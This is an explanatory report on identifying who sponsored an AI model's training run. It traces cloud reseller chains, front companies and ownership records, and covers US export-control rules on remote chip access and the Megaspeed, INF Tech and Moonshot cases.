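# Who really trained this AI model? Front companies, cloud resellers and the records that can identify a sponsor

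## The parties between a sponsor and the chips

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a file of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those weights. Developers train models on specialised chips in data centres, mostly made by Nvidia and very often owned by someone else. The sponsor of a run is the party that directs it, pays for it or receives the finished model, even if another party's name is on the contract. A contractor, a company that signs the contract, a reseller, a cloud company and the data centre's owner may all sit between the sponsor and the chips, sometimes each in a different country. Identifying the sponsor means tracing the run back through these parties.

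### What a training run needs

At each step, the program that trains a language model passes a batch of text through the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Trinity Large, an openly released model from the US start-up Arcee AI, was trained on 17 trillion tokens in this way. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives the batch size as 134,217,728 tokens once the run was well under way.

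According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the Trinity Large run occupied 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 33 days, or about 1.6 million chip-hours. A single chip would have needed about 185 years. Smaller models can take far less computing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes training a model with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 hours, using 160 chips of an older Nvidia type, for a total of some 6,300 chip-hours. A research group could plausibly get that much through one account at one provider, without a chain of companies.

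The 2,048 chips also needed a fast network between them. Arcee's team split the work into 2,048 parallel shares, according to notes on the run by the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood. At full batch size, that makes 65,536 tokens per chip. The chips had to combine their corrections before the next step could start, which happened about every 22 seconds at the run's average pace. NVIDIA identifies the network as its own InfiniBand product.

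Somebody had to reserve two thousand linked chips for more than a month, and a reservation of that size leaves a contract, invoices and a power bill, which can help trace the sponsor. There may be several reservations, though. Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that a developer can spread a very large workload over several clusters, which obscures the total.

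### The chain of parties

The fullest version of the chain has eight parties. The contracts in the table are the usual ones; actual deals vary a good deal.

| Party | What it contributes | Usual contract with the next party |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Instructions, money, or a destination for the weights | Development or services agreement; inside a corporate group, often no more than a budget |
| Developer | Code, training data, the engineers who run the job | Agreement under which another company buys the computing |
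| Company that signs | A legal name, a bank account, a credit record | Customer agreement and order form |
| Reseller | Capacity from one or more providers, with access, set-up and billing | Resale agreement, or a customer agreement that permits resale |
| Cloud or neocloud | A working cluster: servers, network, storage, support | Lease of servers |
| Server lessor | Whole machines for a fixed term | Colocation agreement for the site |
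| Colocation operator | Space, power and cooling | Colocation agreement, if the chip owner places the machines itself; otherwise none |
| Chip owner | Capital and legal title | Purchase from the manufacturer or a distributor |

A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Colocation means renting space, power and cooling for servers that the customer or a third party owns, so a colocation operator may house two thousand chips without having a contract with anyone who uses them. Under a bare-metal lease, the tenant rents whole physical servers and controls the operating system and all the software on them. In a nested tenancy, a tenant rents its capacity to another party, and that capacity can be rented out again several times.

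Few training runs involve eight separate parties. When the largest cloud companies train their own models, they use chips and buildings they own, so one corporate group fills nearly every role. A run can also have two parties in the same role, as when one reseller buys from another.

The literature on AI regulation often uses one term for all the parties in the middle of the table. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) defines a "compute provider" as an entity that provides access to computing power and infrastructure, usually a cloud company, and suggests that the term might also cover technology companies that use their own chips. This breadth is sensible for policy but unhelpful for tracing, since a reseller, a neocloud and a server lessor can all be compute providers to the same run, and only one of them may ever have dealt with the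 company that signed. Each party ordinarily has contracts only with the parties next to it in the chain. A statement that "the provider knew its customer" therefore means little unless the provider is identified.

The companies in the chain also have owners, and the terms for them come from company law and export law. The beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a corporate group, and the location of its headquarters determines how US export rules treat the whole group. A nominee holds shares or an official position on someone else's behalf. A front company buys, rents or signs for another party and hides that party's role. A subsidiary that signs a cloud contract for a parent anyone can look up is not a front company, because the parent's role isn't hidden.

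### Ordinary reasons for a layer

Most intermediaries in this business exist for ordinary reasons, starting with money. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help to regulate AI, attributes developers' habit of renting to the large upfront cost of building data centres. The Decoder puts the price of Arcee's Trinity Large at about $20 million, roughly half of all the venture capital the company had raised. According to Lockwood's notes, the same sum covered four models over six months, including salaries, which seems more likely for so round a figure. Either way, a company of that size does not build a data centre for one model. The firms that do build them borrow, and lenders commonly want the chips in a separate company whose only assets are the hardware and the rental contracts. Like many front companies, that company will have an unfamiliar name, few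 or no staff and a registered address at a law firm.

Computing capacity is scarce, and its owners prefer to sell it under long contracts. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in South-East Asian data centres under contracts of five to seven years. A developer that needs a cluster for 33 days has to find someone who holds a longer contract and will sell part of that capacity, and such deals are a large part of what resellers do.

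Tax and local law account for other layers. A group may route its purchases through one subsidiary to recover sales tax or avoid a withholding tax on payments abroad. Some countries expect a local company to hold the licence, the land or the electricity contract, and public bodies in many places can buy only through approved resellers.

Trinity Large was openly trained through such a chain. Arcee worked with Prime Intellect, which brings several providers' chips into one marketplace and handles access, set-up and billing across them, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, a company profile for investors. Prime Intellect was in turn a customer of the neocloud Nebius. Nebius' customer story, also titled *Prime Intellect*, says that experiments on one of its clusters led to Trinity Large. The final training then took place on B300 systems, but the customer story doesn't name their owner. All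 the firms involved had reason to advertise their part, yet the company at the bottom of the chain is still hard to identify from what they published. An extra company or a gap in the chain is therefore something for an investigator to explain, but neither is evidence of concealment by itself.

### Four answers to "who trained it"

The question "who trained this model?" combines at least four others. Who wrote the training code and ran it? Who paid? Who could order the run, change it or stop it? And who received the weights, either at the end or as checkpoints, the copies saved during training?

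In this invented case, five parties in five countries have different roles in one training run. Birchmere, a German manufacturer, wants a model that reads engineering drawings. Its board approves the run, chooses the data and keeps the right to stop the run. Quillon, a contract engineering firm in Poland, writes the code and operates the run. A Luxembourg investment fund pays for it in return for a share of later revenue. The finished weights go to Birchmere's Canadian sister company, which will sell the product. The cloud contract is in the name of a small Singapore company that the fund set up to receive invoices.

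So Quillon ran the training, the fund paid for it, Birchmere decided on it and the Canadian company has the model. Nobody has broken any law. Someone who had only the cloud contract would name the Singapore company, which did none of these things. By the definition given above, the run has three sponsors (Birchmere, the fund and the Canadian company). Quillon is not a sponsor, although only its staff ever logged in to the cluster. Anyone who claims to have found "the sponsor" therefore needs to specify whether that party directed the training, paid for it or received the model.

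Descriptions of real models often switch between these meanings. NVIDIA writes that Arcee trained Trinity Large. Nebius, in a story about Prime Intellect, writes that the model was "trained in partnership with Arcee AI". The paper by Sirovatka and colleagues lists authors from Arcee, Prime Intellect and the data company DatologyAI, and the first two are from Prime Intellect. None of these accounts is false, and they would become a problem only if a legal duty depended on the word "trained".

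### Why the answer matters

Safety rules for advanced AI tend to apply to the developer, so someone has to decide who the developer is. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and its definition includes a company that commissions a model from others and markets it under its own name. In the invented case, that suggests the provider is the Canadian company rather than the engineers who did the work. Regulators also rely heavily on what developers report about themselves, which *Governing Through the Cloud* calls potentially unreliable because developers have growing incentives to obscure the facts. The study adds that a company should not escape oversight by classing its computing as internal use or by failing to identify itself as the customer.

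If a model is used in a cyberattack, or proves able to help someone make a weapon, the authorities will want to identify whoever decided to build it and, more urgently, everyone who has a copy. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists attribution after an incident as one use of cloud providers' records. But even a perfect record of who paid for the training may be of little help if the weights went to someone else.

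The question has been most pressing, however, in export control. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China on the grounds that the systems trained on them can have military uses. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the fund manager Stephen Wu as saying that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". Wu gave the example of a customer in Shenzhen logging in to a chip installed in Johor, Malaysia, in full compliance with the rules.

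The legal basis for that position dates from January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, answered an enquiry about grid and cloud computing (BIS, 2009). It reasoned that a company supplying computing capacity does not ship goods, software or technology to the user. The service itself therefore fell outside the export regulations, and the provider had no duty under them to ask about a customer's nationality. However, a US provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

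The opinion also covered computers that had been exported from the United States on condition that nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, could not use them, even remotely. BIS held that this condition did not apply in a cloud where a user might be on any of many machines, because there were no records to show which one. BIS maintained its general position in a later opinion, BIS (2014), on software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it.

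Still, Wu's sentence is a little too simple. Since 17 November 2023, a shipment of advanced chips has also needed a licence if the recipient, wherever it is located, belongs to a group headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that BIS restated this rule in May 2026 because the industry was confused about it. The test applied to the ultimate parent of the company that took delivery, so if a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners received the chips and then rented them to a Chinese developer, the shipment could pass. Diversion, which means sending controlled chips to a user or place other than the one declared, broke the rules, but logging in from Shenzhen to use chips held abroad did not.

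Chinese companies have used this freedom openly. Tan (May 2026) cites a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company, and calls such rentals perfectly legal, even in data centres inside the United States. Tan notes that BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to chip export licences but historically did not. In August 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI firms rent Nvidia chips overseas.

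The exemption for rentals ended on 19 November 2026, when a BIS rule on remote access took effect. The rule also makes an assertion about the legality of earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "contestable". If a model was trained before that date, an investigator cannot assume that anyone in the chain had to ask where the customer's parent company was, or that anyone recorded the answer.

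## How rental chains hide the last customer: Megaspeed and other cases

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could lawfully rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia but could not lawfully have them delivered to Shanghai. Rental and smuggling can both begin with an ordinary purchase by a South-East Asian company, so an investigator cannot distinguish them from the purchase papers alone. The investigator also needs to know where the servers went afterwards and who logged in to them. In the largest case so far, involving the Singapore neocloud Megaspeed, reporters have seen contracts worth billions of dollars, but both questions remain largely unanswered.

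### Megaspeed and its owners

Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Free Malaysia Today.

Megaspeed grew out of the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese video-game company, and had links to another, Century Huatong. The Financial Times traced this history through company filings and about a dozen people, and 정 (2026) summarizes the findings in Korean in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나*. The US government also lists "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

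This origin may explain the four days. According to 정, Nvidia asked large buyers for at least three years of company records and for evidence that most of their managers and owners were not Chinese nationals. A company founded that week would have no such records, but one built on an existing business might have them. It is not publicly known which documents Nvidia saw.

According to press accounts of its Singapore filings, Megaspeed has two officers and a single shareholder, a company called Swiftdata, and its assets grew from $33 million one year to about $3 billion the next. Swiftdata is also a private Singapore company, so anyone looking for Megaspeed's beneficial owner must next find out who owns Swiftdata.

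### The contracts, link by link

Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. That total includes loans, deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it is not a sales figure. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries the main story and gives the total in Singapore dollars.

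The hardware came in through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate. Its main recorded supplier was Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to the Chinese manufacturer Inspur. In March 2023 the United States put Inspur on the Entity List, a trade blacklist; companies on it need a licence to receive American technology. Aivres was not on the list and could keep buying from Nvidia.

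The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) includes Reuters' list of the largest transactions. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 computing modules with Nvidia's GB300 chips for $804 million, and it paid or agreed to pay another $136 million for accompanying components. Four further orders, worth about $1.6 billion, covered some 6,500 servers with the older H100 and H200 chips. These purchases from Aivres total roughly $2.5 billion. The Financial Times found that Speedmatrix declared $4.6 billion in imports from Aivres over the year from December 2024. The two figures can both be right, because orders and customs declarations measure different things over different periods.

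Speedmatrix then rented colocation space for the machines. One approval covers 96 megawatts from YTL DC South for seven years at $897 million, with a bank guarantee of $300 million. Speedmatrix also leased 18 megawatts from the Singapore operator DayOne, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Leases like these would not ordinarily mention who used the chips.

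The records also include about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's own Singapore and Malaysian companies. A customer could therefore sign a contract in Singapore for machines owned by a Malaysian company and housed in a third company's building.

The customer that appears most often is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Two entries for it from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's then-current Blackwell chips. (Reuters' main story calls the second an order.) Both amended an agreement under which Megaspeed would supply computing power until March 2028. A later $1.1 billion supplement added 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) for delivery by 28 February 2026.

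The quantities link these entries to the purchases. Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules from Aivres, and 44,820 divided by 249 is exactly 180. Nvidia rates a full rack of 72 Blackwell chips at 180 petaflops for standard 16-bit calculations. So the supplement very probably describes the same 249 modules, which Speedmatrix was buying for $940 million, including components, and Apex was to use for $1.1 billion. Speedmatrix also ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and one entry among the Apex deals is for the same number of computing modules. Anyone with access to contracts at both ends of a chain can look for such matches, which remain even if a reseller changes company names.

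The deposits are also large relative to the price of the hardware. Both March entries work out to about $3.45 million per system, while the GB300 modules cost $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with their components. These figures may be for different models, but Apex seems to have deposited roughly the full price of the machines in advance. If so, Alibaba's subsidiary has a good claim to be the party that paid, by the tests in the previous section.

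A deposit of that size also matters legally. Alibaba is headquartered in China, so Apex needed a licence to receive advanced chips itself, though not to rent them. If Speedmatrix bought the chips for its own account and kept control of them, the arrangement was a rental financed by an unusually large customer deposit. If it bought them on Apex's behalf, the US rules of 2023 may have applied. The terms covering ownership, control of the servers and return of the deposit would help to decide which it was, but they are not public.

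Apex is also the last company in the paper trail. AsiaOne reports that the documents do not disclose the end users or whether Chinese firms had remote access. *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times account of how Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, and quotes Alibaba's one-word reply, "groundless". Apex could have used the capacity for its parent, passed it to another Alibaba company or rented it to outsiders. Whoever used it could have trained models or only run finished ones.

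### The official inquiries

The US inquiry began in 2024, after monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, US agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company on site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

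The "no sell" listing may not have stopped sales. The $804 million order to Aivres dates from July 2025, a month after the listing, and the imports counted by the Financial Times cover the year from December 2024. Reuters could not establish which orders the parties fulfilled, so this doesn't prove that new chips arrived after the listing. But a manufacturer's list only works if its server makers follow it too. By December 2026 Nvidia was completing a review of Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

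On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put seven companies on the Entity List, among them Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the wording, which refers to a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion". A risk is enough for a listing, so BIS did not have to show that any chip had been diverted. DayOne responded by contacting its lenders on 24 November, and it is moving to end Speedmatrix's lease.

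Singapore's police and customs service had opened a separate investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but making false declarations is an offence under its own law.

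The police concluded that Alice Huang was one of Megaspeed's key controllers, as well as its chief executive and chairwoman. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore has barred her from returning. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, adds that the authorities cited the limited information they had received. They had asked in 2025 about Supermicro, a US server maker, and got little help. The finding of insufficient evidence therefore does not clear her, and the investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

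Malaysia has stressed the same distinction. Its trade ministry said in November that officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant only as part of routine monitoring, and that the visits did not clear the company. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required one to re-export high-performance US chips. The ministry is checking whether anyone re-exported them improperly (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

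Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. It says Alice Huang left the company on 30 August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says Apex never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions.

### Proved, alleged and unknown

As of early December 2026, very little about Megaspeed has been proved to a court's standard. Published reports mention no criminal charges against the company. The firmest facts are government findings that Speedmatrix brought its own servers into Malaysia and that Alice Huang had more control over Megaspeed than she told the police. The contracts with Apex and Aivres are almost as well supported. One news agency has reviewed the records in detail, but neither Megaspeed nor Alibaba answered its questions about them.

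Diversion to China remains an allegation. People who spoke to the Financial Times said that a large share of the chips from Aivres went on to China, some with the help of a Cambodian criminal network. The group that the newspaper connected with that network denies any part in smuggling. In late 2024, BIS officials found advanced chips at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia still in their boxes rather than installed in servers, and took this as a sign that someone might send them to China. Uninstalled chips are easier to move, but they may also be waiting for a power connection.

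The third kind of support is hardware found in the wrong place. Free Malaysia Today reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the New York Times traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms tied to her. If the Shanghai report is right, restricted chips did reach China, but their connection to Megaspeed is through Huang. A serial number that appeared on both an Aivres invoice and a server in Shanghai would be much stronger evidence.

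Most of what someone tracing a training run would want to know is still unknown. Reuters could not establish who ultimately used all the equipment, which deals went through or whether any required licences existed. No public record connects Megaspeed's machines to the training of a particular model. Rental and diversion may both have happened, since a company with thousands of servers can rent out most of them and sell the rest.

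### INF Tech's rented servers in Indonesia

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal described a smaller chain that is easier to follow because its last customer is named. Aivres sold 32 racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for roughly $100 million. The intended user was INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. The price was about $3.1 million a rack, close to what Speedmatrix agreed to pay for its modules.

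Each step appears to have been lawful at the time. Aivres was free to buy the chips, regardless of Inspur's status. Indosat, which took delivery, is not headquartered in China, and INF Tech only rented computing power, reportedly for civilian use.

A lawful rental can leave its last customer out of the hardware's sales and import records, even without a front company. In this chain, Indosat is an established operator with a public record and other customers, and no one alleged that the servers left Indonesia. But Nvidia's sales ledger would show a California buyer, and an Indonesian import declaration would show Indosat. INF Tech's name would appear only in the rental contract and in any records Indosat kept of its use of the servers.

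### Moonshot and the unnamed party in Thailand

In the case of Moonshot AI, the user is named, a Chinese developer, but almost nothing else is publicly known. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on benchmarks. A senior White House official then accused the company of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand, as Stanciuc reported in August. China Money Network reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot gained access to high-end chips in Thailand.

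The accusation combines two claims, remote use and smuggling, that need separate evidence. Using chips in Thailand remotely was legal that summer if the Thai company had acquired them properly, so proof of remote use would not be evidence of smuggling. The official had not coordinated the statement with the Commerce Department. A few days later, BIS began its own review, which also separated the two issues. It had one list of countries where black markets move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely.

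Officials have published no contract, invoice or log to support either claim. Megaspeed had a Thai company, which agreed to buy components for 85 racks of Blackwell servers due for installation in Bangkok in April 2025. The shared country is poor evidence of a link between Megaspeed and Moonshot, because many companies rent out chips in Thailand. The model's quality does not identify the supplier either. A strong model suggests that its developer had a lot of computing power, but Moonshot could have got that lawfully from several places.

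### Warning signs and their ordinary causes

In all three cases, the chips were in a South-East Asian country and the user, or suspected user, was in China. Lawful rentals were normally arranged the same way, so this pattern can help an investigator decide where to look but not much more. The other signs vary in strength, and most could have an innocent cause that a company's own records could confirm.

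| Sign | Where it appeared | Ordinary cause | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A young company buys far more than its history would explain | Megaspeed | It has borrowed against long customer contracts | Loan agreements and bank records |
| One customer puts up most of the price of the hardware | Megaspeed | Lenders want a committed customer before they lend | Terms on title, control and the return of deposits |
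| The supplier has ties to a blacklisted company | Megaspeed, INF Tech | The supplier itself may sell lawfully | The supplier's order file, if it names the intended user |
| Nobody names the user, or the company that rented out the chips | Megaspeed, Moonshot | Confidentiality clauses and resale | Customer lists and access logs at each layer |
| Delivered chips stay in their boxes | Megaspeed | The site lacks power, cooling or network equipment | Dated inventories with serial numbers |
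| A controller plays down their own role | Megaspeed | Occasionally, a founder who really has stepped back | Board minutes and bank signing powers |

Nobody seems to have counted how often honest start-ups show these signs, but some clearly do. CoreWeave, a publicly traded US neocloud, reported revenue of about $16 million for 2022 and $1.9 billion for 2024, and Microsoft accounted for 62% of the 2024 revenue. Growing rapidly by serving one large customer is close to standard in this industry. Gaps in the chain are also common, as with the unnamed owner of the chips behind Trinity Large.

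The missing count matters because most companies that show the warning sign could be honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a region has 200 young neoclouds and 10 of them are front companies. If 8 of the 10 fronts and 40% of the 190 honest firms show rapid growth with one dominant customer, the sign picks out 84 companies, and fewer than one in ten of those are fronts.

A second warning sign improves the odds only if its cause differs from the first's. If half of the 8 fronts have chips sitting in boxes, but only 5% of the 76 honest firms do, checking for boxed chips leaves 4 fronts and about 4 honest firms. But fast-growing firms are especially likely to have chips in boxes because they are waiting for power. If a quarter of the honest firms have boxed chips, the same check leaves 4 fronts and 19 honest firms. Treating each sign as independent evidence will therefore make a fast-growing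 company look guilty largely because it is growing fast.

False statements about control are more useful, because growth doesn't cause them and an honest company has little reason to make them. They are also harder to find, since somebody has to compare what a person says with who signed, who paid and who gave the orders. Singapore's police were able to do that with Alice Huang, but issued a warning and brought no charge.

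## Finding the owner behind the company that signed

Singapore's police could check Alice Huang's account of her role because they had the power to demand documents. Most people who want to trace a training run lack that power. They can look up a company's directors in a register, often within minutes and for a few dollars, but most of the evidence about who paid and who gave the orders is in the private records of banks, lenders and employers. Many inquiries therefore end once the public records have been searched.

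### From the register to the bank account

An investigator begins with the exact legal name and registration number on the contract, since corporate groups often give nearly identical names to companies in different countries. The register extract lists the date of formation, the registered address, the officers and, in many countries, the shareholders. Older filings can be more useful than the current extract because they show former names, directors who have resigned and share transfers made shortly before a large order.

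If a shareholder is itself a company, the investigator repeats the search for that company, until reaching a natural person, a publicly traded company or a country whose register gives no names. For Megaspeed, the first search leads to Swiftdata, and the second, for Swiftdata's owner, is still unresolved.

The next step is to search for other companies with the same officers, company secretary or address. A match is stronger evidence of a connection when few other companies share that detail. More than 200,000 companies have their registered address at 1209 North Orange Street in Wilmington, Delaware, because a firm there provides registered addresses, so sharing it is not evidence that two companies are connected. Two companies that share a small office and a telephone number are more likely to be connected.

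| Record | What it can show | How a nominee defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Register extract and old filings | Dates, officers, former names | The named director is genuine but follows someone else's instructions |
| Shareholder list | Who holds legal title to the shares | A private agreement, which nobody files, gives the benefit to another person |
| Shared officers and addresses | Links to other companies | Professional nominees serve hundreds of companies, which creates false links and buries real ones |
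| Loans, guarantees and deposits | Who loses money if the business fails | The money arrives through one more company, whose own funding then needs tracing |
| Bank signatories | Who can move the money | The nominee signs, although someone else decides on each payment |
| Staff | Who hires, pays and manages the people doing the work | The company has no staff, or a contractor supplies them |
| Email domains | Whose systems the staff use every day | The company has its own domain, even if the same people also write from another |

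Records of legal title are the easiest for a sponsor to get around, because a nominee can hold shares for years without doing anything. Running a business through a nominee is harder, because somebody has to approve payments, hire engineers and answer the supplier's questions. A sponsor who wants to stay in charge will usually leave traces of those decisions.

When a company buys computing, its funding is worth checking early because the sums are large and some of the evidence is public. In Singapore and Malaysia, a company must register most kinds of security it gives a lender. In the United States, lenders file similar notices with the states. Searching these records for loans secured on servers can therefore identify the lender without a court order, and the lender will normally have asked who the borrower's customers are.

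Nominees are also common and lawful. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, so foreign owners routinely hire a local nominee. Banks worldwide hold shares in their own names for investors. If a nominee appears on the register, the investigator needs the agreement behind the appointment.

### Who can see the beneficial owner

Governments created beneficial-ownership registers to identify the owners behind nominees. Companies must report their beneficial owners, but the general public cannot freely search the registers in any of the places below.

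| Place | What anyone can look up | Who can see the beneficial owner | Holding that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State filings, which often name officers but rarely shareholders | Mainly government agencies, and banks with the customer's consent; companies formed in the US no longer report | 25% or more |
| European Union | National company registers, many of which include shareholders | Authorities, firms with anti-money-laundering duties, and people with a legitimate interest | More than 25%; from July 2027, 25% or more |
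| Singapore | Officers and shareholders, for a fee, and whether they are nominees | Public agencies | More than 25% |
| Malaysia | Directors and shareholders, for a fee | Authorities, the owners themselves and people they authorise | 20% or more |

The US register has shrunk the most. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must still report, and they can leave out owners who are US persons. California publishes a company's officers but not its shareholders. An outsider can therefore find it harder to identify the owners of a private Californian company than those of a Singaporean one.

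Many EU registers of companies' real owners were open to everyone until November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access on privacy grounds. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, civil-society groups and anyone likely to do business with the company. Member states had until July 2026 to put the detailed access rules into national law. In Singapore, since June 2025, the public can see that a director or shareholder is a nominee, but only public agencies can see who the nominee acts for.

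All of these registers depend on what companies report about themselves, so an official with access still needs bank or employment records to check whether an entry is true.

### Three tests of control

Laws define control in different ways, so a full list of owners doesn't settle who controls a company. Under US Treasury sanctions, a company is off limits if sanctioned parties together own half or more of it, regardless of who runs it. British sanctions law adds a test of actual control. A person has control if they could be expected to get their way in most of the company's affairs, by whatever means. The US chip rules of 2023 depend on where the company's ultimate parent is headquartered.

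Corran, an invented Malaysian company, wants to buy advanced chips. A Chinese server maker owns 30 per cent of it, a distributor in Dubai owns 25 per cent and a Singapore investment company owns the other 45 per cent. The server maker and the distributor are both on the US Entity List but are otherwise unconnected. The shareholders' agreement lets the Singapore company appoint four of Corran's seven directors. The Singapore company belongs to a group headquartered in Tokyo.

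- **Share of ownership:** Listed companies own 30 + 25 = 55 per cent. A 50 per cent rule treats Corran as if it were listed too.
- **Actual control:** The Singapore company controls Corran because it appoints most of the board. Neither listed company can direct the business, and under a pure control test their shares would not matter.
- **Headquarters of the ultimate parent:** The parent is in Tokyo, so Corran counts as part of a Japanese group and would not need the licence that a Chinese group needs.

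Small changes reverse these results. If the United States took the distributor off the list, the listed share would fall to 30 per cent and Corran would pass the ownership test, even if a side agreement gave the server maker control of the whole board. If the Tokyo group moved its headquarters to Shenzhen, Corran would need a licence for its chips, even though nobody had bought or sold any Corran shares.

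The parent test is also harder to apply here because no shareholder has a majority. The Singapore company counts as the parent only because it controls the board. Someone who looked for a majority owner might treat Corran as the top of its own group and then look at its headquarters in Malaysia.

Disclosure thresholds also differ between countries. If one person owns all of the Dubai distributor, that person indirectly holds exactly 25 per cent of Corran. A company in Malaysia must report an owner with that holding, but a company in Singapore must do so only if the holding exceeds 25 per cent or the person has control in some other way.

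Counting shares is the easiest test to apply and also the easiest to get around, because a listed company can limit its stake to 49 per cent. The control test comes closest to what an investigator wants to know, but it depends on agreements and habits that outsiders rarely see.

### The Affiliates Rule

Until 29 September 2025, an Entity List entry applied only to the company it named. A legally separate subsidiary could keep buying unless the seller knew that the goods were for the listed parent. BIS then changed this with an interim rule, known as the Affiliates Rule or 50 per cent rule. According to Cleary Trade Watch (2025), a law firm's trade blog, the rule extended Entity List and Military End-User List restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025) describes it as closing a loophole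 and bringing BIS into line with the Treasury's rule.

According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, direct and indirect holdings both count, and the holdings of several listed companies are added together. That is how Corran reaches 55 per cent. The Treasury's method also does not reduce indirect holdings at each step in a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a cloud company, the cloud company is covered, although the listed company's economic share is only a quarter.

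The rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after trade talks between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, without giving a reason for that date. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again.

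Whether a sale was lawful can therefore depend on its date. In October 2025 a US exporter would ordinarily have needed a licence to sell controlled chips to Corran because of its two listed shareholders. In December 2025 those shareholders would not have made a licence necessary. Kharon, a company that sells sanctions and ownership data, points out that enforcement against diversion and front companies continued throughout the suspension. If Corran was buying for the server maker, the sale was unlawful in either month, but an investigator would have to prove that arrangement rather than rely on ownership percentages.

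### Buyers that pass a list check

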